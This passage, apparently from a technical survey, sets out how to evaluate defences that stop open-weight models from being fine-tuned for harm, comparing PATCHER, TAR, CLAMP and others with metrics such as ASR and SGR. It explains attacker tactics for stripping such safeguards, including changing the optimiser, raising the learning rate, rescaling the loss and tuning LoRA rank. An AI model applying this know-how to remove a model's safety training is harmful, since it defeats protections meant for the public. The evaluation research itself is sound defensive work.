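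Test prompts should appear in neither the defender's training data nor the attacker's, or the evaluator may measure memorised answers. In the PATCHER evaluation, the attacker's examples and some of the test prompts come from the same part of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests and answers, so anyone repeating the test should check for overlap. The AdvBench prompts come from a separate collection, so they are safer to rely on.

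Repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples, shows how much of a result is due to chance. The choice of prompts alone adds a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points with 250 prompts and an ASR near 18%, or nearly 4 points with 100 prompts. An attacker can also run several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so the evaluator should report the worst run along with the average.

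### The designs of two evaluations

Much of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from the tests of PATCHER and the study by Li and colleagues. The table describes the default test in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*.

| What to fix in advance | PATCHER's default test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Lower ASR than ordinary safety training after full-parameter fine-tuning |
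| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, with basic training in following instructions but no earlier safety training |
| Attacker's budget | 2,000 steps of four examples, drawn from 200 harmful examples and 800 of school mathematics; learning rate 0.00001 |
| Harm | Share of answers that another language model, Qwen3-Max, scores 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Ability | Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics |
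| Test prompts | 250 from AdvBench, 250 from BeaverTails and 200 from HEx-PHI, the same for every model |
| Repeats | Five seeds |
| Reference run | The same attack on a model with 15,000 steps of ordinary safety training |

The designers compare averages and set no threshold at which an attack would count as successful. To test an absolute claim with this design, an evaluator has to add separate thresholds for harm and ability. The designers also tried many variations on the default attack but report the results without standard deviations, so small differences between them mean little.

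Li and colleagues tested four immunisation methods, starting from each method's own attack and changing one part of it at a time. They tested IMMA and MIMA on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. CONDNUM changes an image classifier's internal features so that an attacker learns the harmful task slowly, and they tested it on the small classifier ResNet-18. They tested CLAMP on both of these models and on three language models with roughly 1.5 to 2 billion parameters.

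In the image experiments, the attacker trains a small LoRA on twenty pictures in the style of one of five artists. Li and colleagues compare the model's pictures with 100 reference images at five points during training. For MIMA, they use groups of two or three artists. In the classifier experiments, the attacker leaves the network fixed and trains one new layer on its outputs for 50 passes through the data. The four tasks involve recognising cars, dishes and flowers, which are harmless stand-ins for abilities that a developer might want to block.

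For language models, Li and colleagues divided a set of harmful requests into 596 for the defender, 238 for the attacker and 358 for scoring, with no overlap. Two automated judges graded every answer. The design is clean, but they tested only one defence on three small language models.

Li and colleagues also included a control that more evaluators should copy. Some of their attacks use the immunised model's gradients to make tiny changes to the training images. To check whether the gradients mattered, they ran the same attack with random changes of the same maximum size. If the random version had worked equally well, knowledge of the defence would have added nothing. They fixed the step size for the image version of this attack before trying other values, so they could not have chosen it because it gave the best result.

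### A successful attack leaves a usable model

In theory, the attacker's two conditions, harm and competence, are limits on the loss, but an evaluator should test the model's actual answers. An attack succeeds if, at some saved checkpoint $t$ within the budget,

$$\text{ASR}(\theta'_t) \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Ability}(\theta'_t) \ge b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are thresholds that the evaluator chose beforehand. Both conditions have to hold at the same checkpoint. Otherwise an evaluator could combine the ability of an early checkpoint with the harmfulness of a late one, and report a success that no single model achieved.

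A model that agrees to every harmful request and then produces gibberish fails the second condition. A self-destruction defence is meant to cause this outcome, so counting it as a break would penalise the defence for working. With an anchoring defence, it usually means the attacker trained the model too aggressively and should try again.

PATCHER reports this problem with an attack that trained models away from their own refusals. The model degenerated at the default learning rate, so the paper repeats the attack at half that rate. Li and colleagues likewise found that one version of their language-model attack suppressed refusals so strongly that the model became incoherent, so they gave refusal suppression less weight in the objective. If they had kept the first version, the defence might have looked strong only because the attack was badly tuned.

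ASR doesn't reliably reveal this kind of damage. One variation on PATCHER's test replaced the mathematics examples with general instructions. Booster, a rival defence that simulates a single attack step, then had an average ASR of 70.7%, compared with 48.8% for ordinary safety training, so by that measure the attack worked better against Booster. But the attacked Booster model scored only 14.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, while the model with ordinary safety training scored 35.7%. A score well below guessing often means a model has stopped giving valid answers, so an evaluator should read some of its output before deciding whether the attacker gained anything.

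The ability test should include tasks not covered by the attacker's training file. GSM8K alone is a poor choice for PATCHER's default attack, because 800 of the 1,000 training examples come from GSM8K's training set. A model could improve at school mathematics while getting much worse at other tasks.

The threshold $b$ is harder to set than $a$, since any fine-tuning may reduce a model's abilities. A reasonable choice is a fixed share, such as 90%, of the undefended model's score after the same attack. It also helps to compare the attacked model with a smaller model that has no safeguards and that anyone can already download. If the attacked model is less capable than the smaller one, the attacker has gained very little by breaking the defence.

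### Measuring protection with SGR

The similarity gap ratio (SGR) expresses how much immunisation lowers harmful performance, as a percentage of the performance that the attacker would otherwise have reached. Li and colleagues credit it to the designers of IMMA. Let $U_0$ be the harmful-task score of the undefended model after an attack and $U_I$ the score of the immunised model after the same attack. Then

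$$\text{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_0 - U_I}{U_0}$$

If the undefended model reaches 0.60 and the immunised model reaches 0.48, SGR is $100 \times 0.12 / 0.60 = 20$, meaning that immunisation removed a fifth of the harmful performance. An SGR of 100 would mean that immunisation removed all of the harmful performance, and an SGR of 0 would mean that it made no difference.

A negative value means that the immunised model learned the harmful task better than the undefended one did. If the immunised model had reached 0.66 in the example above, SGR would be $-10$, and the attacker would do better to start from the immunised model. IMMA's SGR for the artist Kelly McKernan fell from 23.57 under IMMA's own attack to $-1.53$ when Li and colleagues combined several changes to the training data. A value that close to zero is better read as no protection than as evidence that immunisation helped the attacker.

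Every change to the attack requires a new reference run on the undefended model. Suppose a changed attack raises the immunised model's score from 0.48 to 0.66. Measured against the old reference score of 0.60, the SGR is $-10$. But the changed attack may be stronger against every model. If it raises the undefended model's score to 0.88, the correct SGR is 25, and the defence removes a larger share of the harm than before.

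The error can be very large. Under the original attack on one of the three language models, CLAMP held harmful answers to 1.24%, with an SGR of 79.55, which implies that the undefended model's rate was roughly 6%. Li and colleagues then added an optimised string of text to the attacker's training requests. The immunised model's harmful rate rose to 59.84%, but the undefended model's rose almost as far, to 57.76%. The correct SGR is $-3.61$, so the protection had disappeared. With the old reference run, SGR would have been about $-900$.

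Without a reference run, a weak attack can also make a defence look good. When the attacker used the Muon optimiser against PATCHER, the average ASR was only 4.0%, and the paper concluded that Muon posed no threat. But Muon reached only 7.1% against ordinary safety training, so with these settings it was a poor attack on either model, and the result is almost no evidence of how well PATCHER works.

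The attack that trained models away from their refusals and then applied ordinary harmful fine-tuning had an average ASR of 28.1% against PATCHER in its shorter version. PATCHER's designers describe it as robust to this attack, but they also report a lower ASR of 21.3% for ordinary safety training, which gives an SGR of about $-32$. These single figures, reported without standard deviations, show no benefit from PATCHER under this attack, but they don't establish that it made matters worse.

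A low score for the immunised model is informative only if the same attack works on the undefended model. The evaluator can check this by applying the joint success rule to the reference run first. If the reference run fails, the attack needs more tuning before the evaluator can say the defence survived it.

The two models should also differ only in the immunisation. Li and colleagues start IMMA and its reference run from the same concept-erased model. PATCHER's reference model receives ordinary safety training on the same safe examples. Without that training, the protection attributed to PATCHER would include what any developer gets from teaching a model to refuse.

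SGR can mislead even with a good reference run. The Muon figures give an SGR of 44, although the two models differ by only about three percentage points. The formula also treats zero as the lowest possible score. If the scores of 0.60 and 0.48 came from a test with four options per question, random guessing would score about 0.25. Immunisation would then have removed 0.12 of the 0.35 above chance, or 34%, but SGR would still be 20.

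Li and colleagues compute SGR separately at each checkpoint and then average the results, so a defence that merely delays learning can have a respectable average SGR. Suppose the undefended model scores 0.20 at one checkpoint and 0.80 at a later one, while the immunised model scores 0.10 and 0.76. The two SGRs are 50 and 5, which average 27.5. Averaging the scores first gives 0.50 and 0.43, and an SGR of only 14.

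The same happens across measures. IMMA's SGR of 17.63 for Van Gogh's style is the average of 3.58, 27.88 and 21.42 from three measures of image similarity. Li and colleagues report the absolute scores beside their ratios, so readers can catch most of these problems.

### The tamper resistance integral

SGR ignores ability, and a measurement at the end of a run ignores how long the defence held. Dahlgren and Muhamed try to address both with the tamper resistance integral. They test a model every 100 steps during an attack and multiply two scores, each between 0 and 1:

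$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\,\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is the model's error rate on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. As written, the integral grows with the number of steps $T$, but the published scores lie between 0 and 1. This corresponds to dividing by $T$, which makes each score an average of the product over the attack.

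It matters that safety and capability are multiplied before integrating. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, and fully capable but unsafe for the second half, safety and capability each average 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but integrating the product gives 0 because the model never had both at once.

However, the measure treats safety and capability as interchangeable, although they matter differently when judging an attack. Suppose one model has safety 0.9 and capability 0.3 throughout, while another has safety 0.3 and capability 0.9. Both score 0.27. The first is barely usable and contains little knowledge of hazardous biology, so the defence may have worked as designed. The second is competent and answers most of the hazardous questions correctly, so the defence has failed.

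Dahlgren and Muhamed allow for unequal weights by raising the two scores to different powers. Squaring safety gives $0.9^2 \times 0.3 = 0.243$ for the first model and $0.3^2 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for the second. This separates the two models, but the mathematics doesn't determine which power is right, so an evaluator has to choose it before the test and defend the choice.

TAR's results show why the two curves should be reported with the combined score. TAR averaged 0.917 on safety and 0.144 on capability. It came last of the eleven models, with an integral that Dahlgren and Muhamed give as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. A safety score of 0.917 means the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so much of that safety probably came from the model no longer answering properly.

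Whether this counts against TAR depends on when its capability fell. If it was low before the attack began, the defence failed the stability requirement, and every ordinary user gets a weaker model. If it collapsed only during harmful training, the attacker is the one left with a weaker model. The integral does not separate these cases, so an evaluator should also report capability at step 0 and run a benign fine-tuning test.

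The integral also needs a reference run. Latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321 on Llama 3 8B. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that it outperformed an undefended model at 0.316, but these scores are no evidence that the defence helped. The undefended model was Llama 3.1 8B, a later version, and the difference of 0.005 is much smaller than the 0.022 by which the undefended model's score changed when they halved the number of examples per step.

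The integral is an average, so it suits comparisons of how quickly different defences fail. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether an attack succeeded, because an attacker can save every checkpoint and needs only one good one. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, so the last checkpoint may not be the attacker's best.

### How much depends on the judge

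ASR also depends on which judge grades the answers. The PATCHER paper used Qwen3-Max and counted only answers with the top score of 5, which means that the model fully carried out the harmful request. Four other language models then graded the results of the default attack. The table gives their ASRs on AdvBench, with an SGR calculated from each pair.

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | SGR |
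|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 56.0% | 18.2% | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.2% | 20.5% | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.1% | 21.9% | 30 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.5% | 14.0% | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 15.7% | 28 |

PATCHER does better under every judge, so the direction of the result looks sound, but its size looks unreliable. The headline SGR is 68, but it is 30 or below under all four alternative judges. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, PATCHER leads by 8.7 points, and the standard deviation of its ASR across runs is 8.2.

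Stricter judging alone would not cause this. If a judge missed the same share of harmful answers from both models, both ASRs would fall in proportion and SGR would stay the same. Something similar happened with the optimised string that Li and colleagues added to the attack on CLAMP. The immunised model's harmful rate was 59.84% under one judge and 72.19% under the other, but the SGRs were $-3.61$ and $-3.91$. For PATCHER, switching from Qwen3-Max to DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly halved the reference ASR but slightly raised PATCHER's, so the difference between the judges must depend on which model's answers they are scoring.

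The results also depend on the scoring threshold. When the designers counted Qwen3-Max scores of 4 and above as successful attacks, ASR rose to 30.8% for PATCHER and 65.5% for ordinary safety training, and SGR fell to 53. A score of 4 means that the answer contains prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

Human labels are the obvious way to check a judge. PATCHER compares its judge, Qwen3-Max, with one undergraduate's labels on 200 AdvBench answers. Qwen3-Max flagged 54 answers as harmful and the student agreed on 42, so its precision was 77.8%. The student labelled 51 answers harmful in all, so its recall was 82.4%. Precision and recall were 81.0% and 69.4% on BeaverTails, and 74.4% and 86.5% on HEx-PHI.

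On AdvBench the judge's mistakes nearly cancel out. It wrongly flagged 12 answers and missed 9, for a total of 54 against the student's 51. But they need not cancel for each model separately. Let $q$ be the share of answers that the judge flags and $\pi$ the share that are really harmful. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

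The AdvBench labels give $s = 42/51$ and $f = 12/149$. With these values, PATCHER's ASR of 18.2% becomes about 14%, and the reference ASR of 56.0% becomes about 65%. This correction makes PATCHER's advantage look larger, although it looks smaller under the other four judges. The correction is valid only if Qwen3-Max makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models' answers, and the disagreement between judges is good reason to doubt that.

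The designers report precision and recall by prompt set but not by defence, so their labels cannot settle the question. To measure the size of an effect, an evaluator should have at least two people label a sample of answers from each attacked model, including the one in the reference run, without telling them which model wrote each answer.

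## Changing the optimiser, the trained parameters and the training length

The easiest way to make an attack differ from the one a defence simulated is to keep the same data and loss but change how the training runs. Anyone who holds the weights can do this by editing a few settings, often without understanding the defence at all.

### Training for longer

Training for more steps tests whether a defence depends on the attacker stopping early. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, isolated the effect of extra steps by keeping the data and the loss fixed. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, smoothed unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then fine-tuned the 24 defended models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of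 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the examples, which took 3,375 steps at a batch size of eight. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

The team saved 21 checkpoints per run and measured harmfulness and ability at each. The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request, averaged over 1,000 prompts outside the attacker's training data. Ability is average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests. The paper plots both against the amount of training and calls the results "cost curves". These are more useful than one final score because readers who disagree about how much training an attacker could realistically do can each look at the amount they consider realistic.

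In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The count of 72 is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems, because it includes even a rise of 0.022. The reference runs are stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so after three passes the defences made almost no difference to how harmful the model had become.

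Other cases look different once ability comes in. The table gives four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
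| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama-2, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse, but here the attacker's model lost only seven points of accuracy. Qwen3 came closer to collapse with VAA. Its final accuracy was about chance, so the model would be little use to anyone.

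VAA on Zephyr is the only real exception, and it also stayed below 0.069 at the two lower learning rates. However, it started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Ordinary users would experience most of that loss before anyone attacked the model, so this version of VAA has a stability problem even if its resistance is genuine.

Zloczower and colleagues used a single seed for every run, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats, so we can't tell from these data how much the VAA result would vary if someone rebuilt the defence. They also used the 600 ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, which may make those four look better than they are. The attacks ran for only three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might fail with longer training.

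There is also some doubt about whether the extra training length caused the damage. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so those defences gave little protection against this attack from early on. To show that length defeats a defence, an evaluator needs a short run in which the defence works and a continuation of that run in which it fails.

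TAR comes closer to that pattern. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity version in which the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in a thousand for the correct next token. Against LLMU, an unlearning method with no special protection against fine-tuning, the same attack reduced the loss to a level indicating recovered knowledge in under 20 steps. When the designers varied the length of TAR's simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss higher for longer.

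But five repeats with different training orders agreed only for about the first 500 steps. The designers missed this at first because a bug made the shuffling library ignore the seeds they had set, so their tests repeated orders already used to train the defence. Anyone testing beyond the claimed budget should confirm that changing the seed changes the order of the examples.

### What a longer simulated attack can buy

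A defender can respond to longer attacks by simulating longer ones. Proposition 1 in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* partly supports this approach.

Suppose the real attacker takes $T_{\text{test}}$ steps of plain gradient descent on the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, with learning rate $\eta$. Write $z_t(\theta)$ for the weights after $t$ of those steps, starting from the released weights $\theta$. The defender wants the safe loss to be low at the end of the attack, and therefore needs the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$. By the chain rule this is

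$$g = J^{\top}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{test}}}), \qquad J = (I - \eta H_{T_{\text{test}}-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0)$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss at step $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how a small change in the released weights carries through to the attacked weights. Computing it means differentiating through the entire attack, so PATCHER leaves it out, as TAR does. PATCHER also stops the simulated attack after $T_{\text{train}}$ steps. The defender ends up using $\hat g = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(z_{T_{\text{train}}})$ in place of $g$.

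Let $\sigma = \lVert \hat g - g \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$ be the relative error. When $T_{\text{train}} \le T_{\text{test}}$ and $\eta$ is small enough, Proposition 1 gives

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_h T_{\text{test}} + M_s G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

The constants $M_h$ and $M_s$ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change as the weights move, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. When $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough update by the defender will lower the loss the defender cares about.

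The term with $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of stopping the simulation too soon, and it vanishes when the two lengths match. The term with $T_{\text{test}}$ alone remains, because it comes from leaving out $J$. Every step of the attack multiplies another factor into $J$, each factor can differ from the identity by up to $\eta M_h$, and the defender ignores all of them. For matching lengths $T$ the exact bound is

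$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_h)^{-T} - 1$$

If $\eta M_h = 0.0001$, a value invented for illustration, the bound is 0.03 at 300 steps, 0.22 at 2,000 and 1.72 at 10,000. By 10,000 steps, it no longer guarantees that the defender's updates go in a useful direction. So a defender who matches every increase in the attacker's budget still gets a weaker guarantee each time.

The proposition gives only an upper bound, so the true error may be much smaller. It also assumes that the real and simulated attacks share their data and learning rate and use plain gradient descent, whereas PATCHER's own training uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. Nor does it explain the experiments very well. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 simulated steps to 300 shortens the gap from 1,950 steps to 1,700, so the mismatch term shrinks by only about 13%. Yet that change took PATCHER from weak protection to nearly the best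 it reached. PATCHER's designers see this result as agreeing with the intuition behind their theorem, but that intuition accounts only for the direction of the effect, not its size.

The proposition doesn't cover an attacker who stops before $T_{\text{train}}$. PATCHER also computes its defence loss only on the released model and on the model with the whole attack vector added, whereas TAR computes its loss at several points along the simulated attack. An evaluator of PATCHER should therefore save checkpoints well before step 300 as well as running the attack past it.

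### Learning rate and schedule

A higher learning rate tests how far from the released weights the protection extends. Under Adam, each step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. PATCHER's simulated attack takes 300 steps at a rate of 0.00001, so it can shift a weight by about 0.003. At ten times that rate, 30 steps can shift it as far. Larger steps may also jump across a narrow region where the defence works, which small steps would have to pass through. PATCHER's default test uses the same learning rate as its simulated attack, so it does not show whether the defence holds at higher rates.

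Li and colleagues changed only the attacker's learning rate and measured the undefended model again at each new rate. The table shows SGR at the learning rate from the original evaluations and at three and ten times that rate. The figures for image generators are averages over five artists, or over four groups of artists for MIMA.

| Defence and task | Original rate | Three times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
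| IMMA, artists' styles | 20.0 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP, artists' styles | 29.5 | 20.6 | 9.2 |
| MIMA, several styles at once | 20.8 | not reported | −5.3 |
| CLAMP, recognising cars | 38.1 | 28.5 | 23.2 |
| CLAMP, recognising flowers | 20.6 | 12.9 | 6.9 |

Raising the rate to ten times the original helped the attacker specifically against IMMA and CLAMP. The undefended image model's similarity to the artists' work fell by an average of 0.009, while similarity rose by 0.100 for the models immunised with IMMA and by 0.127 for those immunised with CLAMP.

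CLAMP lost less protection than IMMA. Against an attacker imitating Kelly McKernan, its SGR was still 23.8 at the highest learning rate, and it kept a similar share of its protection on cars. Some of the CLAMP results are noisy. For Tyler Edlin at the highest rate, SGR was 6.7 with a standard deviation of 11.9. One reason to expect CLAMP to weaken at higher rates is that contraction depends on step size. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two runs by $|1 - \eta\lambda|$. This factor is below 1 only when $\eta < 2/\lambda$, so a large enough rate turns contraction into expansion.

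A defender could respond by immunising the model against the attacker's new learning rate. Li and colleagues tried this at three times the original rate, and it did not restore the protection.

These experiments compare the two models at the same learning rate, which is right for calculating SGR. An attacker would tune the rate for each model, so it is also worth comparing the best run on the immunised model with the best run on the undefended one. Both fine-tuned models should pass the test of ability, because similarity to one artist's style doesn't show whether an image generator can still draw anything else.

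The learning rate usually changes during a run according to a schedule. A common schedule raises the rate from near zero to a peak during a warm-up, then lowers it along a cosine curve. An evaluator can roughly compare schedules by summing the learning rate over all steps, since that sum limits how far the weights can move. A constant rate $\eta$ for $n$ steps gives a sum of $n\eta$, and a cosine schedule with the same peak and number of steps gives about half that.

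An early checkpoint from a long run understates what a short attack can do if the learning rate is still warming up. In *A Few Steps Further* the warm-up lasts 337 steps, so the learning rates up to the checkpoint at step 104 add up to only about 16 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who planned to take only 104 steps would compress the whole schedule into them and get the equivalent of about 50 steps at the peak rate. Zloczower and colleagues therefore warn against reading their early checkpoints as the minimum an attacker needs. Testing a claim that a defence holds for 100 steps requires a separate attack with a schedule designed for 100 steps.

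### Batch size and a large red-teaming exercise

Batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step. The variance of the gradient is proportional to $1/b$ for a batch of $b$ examples, so the weights follow a noisier path when batches are small. Changing the batch size tests whether the defence relies on the attacker's path being about as noisy as the simulated one. It also changes how much data the attacker processes, unless the attacker adjusts the number of steps to match.

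PATCHER reports that its defence weakened as the attacker's training set grew. It suggests that noise may play a part, with larger sets producing more varied training paths, some of which reach directions that the simulated attacks never covered. Changing the batch size while keeping the examples fixed would test this more directly, since the paper's default attack uses the same batch size as the simulated one.

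The TAR paper includes batch size in a much wider sweep. It reports 26 attacks on the biosecurity version and 24 on each of the versions for chemical security and cybersecurity, all repeated with three seeds. The attacks varied in optimiser, number of steps, learning rate, schedule, batch size, dataset and whether they trained all parameters or used a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, where guessing scores 25%, and accuracy on unrelated subjects before any attack.

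| Domain | Hazardous questions, undefended | After attack, best rival defence | After attack, TAR | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR withstood most of the attacks, including some that used data absent from its training, which is real evidence of resistance. However, the defence lowered accuracy on other subjects by seven to thirteen points. The sweep also showed that its resistance was uneven against LoRA-style training and some learning rates. Because so many settings varied, the averages do not show the effect of batch size alone.

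The biosecurity average of 35.2% over 26 attacks could hide successful attacks. In a hypothetical example, the mean would be the same if 20 attacks had scored 25% and the other six about 69%, almost the level of the undefended model.

TAR's post-attack score for the undefended model also appears to come from the untouched model rather than from reference runs, because it is exactly the same as the pre-attack score in all three domains. If one of the 26 attacks was so badly tuned that it would have damaged any model, it would count in TAR's favour. The rival defences provide a partial check, because their scores after the same attacks show that, on average, the attacks recovered a lot of knowledge.

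### The update rule

Changing the update rule tests whether the protection belongs to the model or to one method of descending the loss. Some defences try to make the harmful gradient small. Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of fixed length $\alpha$ along the gradient $g_h$. To first order that drop is

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert}\right) \approx \alpha \lVert g_h \rVert$$

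so the penalty pushes the size of the gradient down. An attacker using plain gradient descent would then take tiny steps. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If a defence made every gradient a thousand times smaller, both quantities would shrink by the same factor and Adam's steps would hardly change. A defence that only makes gradients small needs testing with Adam, or simply with a higher learning rate.

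A subtler approach is to make the harmful loss steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. This slows plain gradient descent however well the attacker chooses the learning rate. Consider the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000\,w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

which is lowest at zero. Its curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the ratio of the two, 1,000, is its condition number. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - 1000\eta$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \eta$. The steep direction limits the learning rate, because above $\eta = 0.002$ the value of $w_1$ grows without limit. At $\eta = 0.001$, $w_1$ reaches zero immediately but $w_2$ shrinks by only a thousandth per step. Reducing it a hundredfold takes

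$$\frac{\ln 100}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}600 \text{ steps.}$$

The best constant rate brings this down to about 2,300.

The attacker can rescale the steep direction by defining $v_1 = \sqrt{1000}\,w_1$ and $v_2 = w_2$. The loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1^2 + v_2^2)$, its condition number is 1, and gradient descent with $\eta = 1$ reaches the minimum in a single step. Rescaling does not move the minimum, so all the protection came from the coordinates the attacker was using. Even without rescaling, gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, would get close to the minimum in fewer than 200 steps with well-chosen settings.

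CONDNUM uses this effect on image classifiers, where the attacker trains only one new layer on the network's features. A squared-error loss is exactly quadratic in that layer's weights. Its curvature is the Gram matrix of the features, which measures how strongly each pair of features varies together. CONDNUM changes the network so that this matrix has a high condition number on the harmful task and a low one on the original task.

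In the CONDNUM experiments by Li and colleagues, the attacker used the best learning rate for each dataset, in keeping with the theory behind the defence. Li and colleagues then replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches, with Adam. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's classifier.

| Task | SGD, undefended | SGD, immunised | Adam, undefended | Adam, immunised |
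|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3% | 22.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| Food-101 | 47.7% | 45.5% | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2% | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 11.7% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

SGR fell from 35.6 to 10.1 on VMMRdb-196 and from 5.6 to 0.9 on Flowers-102. On Stanford Cars the accuracies imply a smaller fall, from about 20 to 14.5. So CONDNUM still offered some resistance to Adam, but on all four tasks an attacker using Adam on the immunised model did better than one using SGD on the undefended model.

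Adam isn't the strongest attack on this assumption either. It adjusts the step for each weight separately, which works best when the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. When each direction combines many weights, an attacker would need something closer to the exact rescaling in the example. This is easy for a single layer. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so the Gram matrix is 512 by 512 and a laptop can invert it. With squared error, the attacker can solve for the best layer directly, without gradient descent. If the immunised features have lost information about the harmful task, some protection would survive even this attack, so running it would distinguish lost information from slow convergence.

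Language models are harder to rescale. The full matrix of curvatures for a model with eight billion weights would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so attackers have to approximate it. Slowing convergence may therefore hinder an attacker more on a large network than on a single layer. But a claim that a defence slows convergence is about particular optimisers, and a defender who makes it should name them. This applies to BECON, which is claimed only to slow harmful fine-tuning. Asking which optimisers are covered is also a sensible place to start when evaluating spectral deformation, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which *A Few Steps Further* groups with defences that reshape the loss landscape.

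As with PATCHER's trial of Muon, a new update rule needs its own tuning before a failed attack means anything.

### LoRA rank and full-parameter training

The rank $r$ of a LoRA update $BA$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and it limits how many independent directions the update can use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 4 means training about 33,000 parameters and rank 32 about 262,000, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. Raising the rank tests whether the defender has protected only the directions that a low-rank update can reach.

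Li and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 32 in steps while keeping the learning rate fixed. They did this for two artists.

| Defence and artist | SGR at rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Van Gogh | 17.6 | 14.8 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| CLAMP, Van Gogh | 18.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan | 37.2 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 29.7 |

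Every row shows weaker protection, but some protection always remained, and CLAMP's hardly changed at rank 8. With these two defences, tripling the learning rate generally weakened protection more than multiplying the rank by eight. The two settings also interact, because many LoRA implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by $r$, so changing the rank can change the size of the update as well as the directions it can take. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of rank should state that constant and retune the learning rate at each rank.

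Full-parameter training removes the limit on rank entirely. It can reach any set of weights that LoRA can reach, so it might seem enough to test a defence against full-parameter training alone. That would be right if the defence guaranteed that no harmful and competent model lay within reach. Defences trained on simulated attacks guarantee nothing of the sort, and LoRA takes a different route through the weights. Let $G_W$ be the gradient that full-parameter training would use for a matrix $W$. LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$, and a first step of plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by

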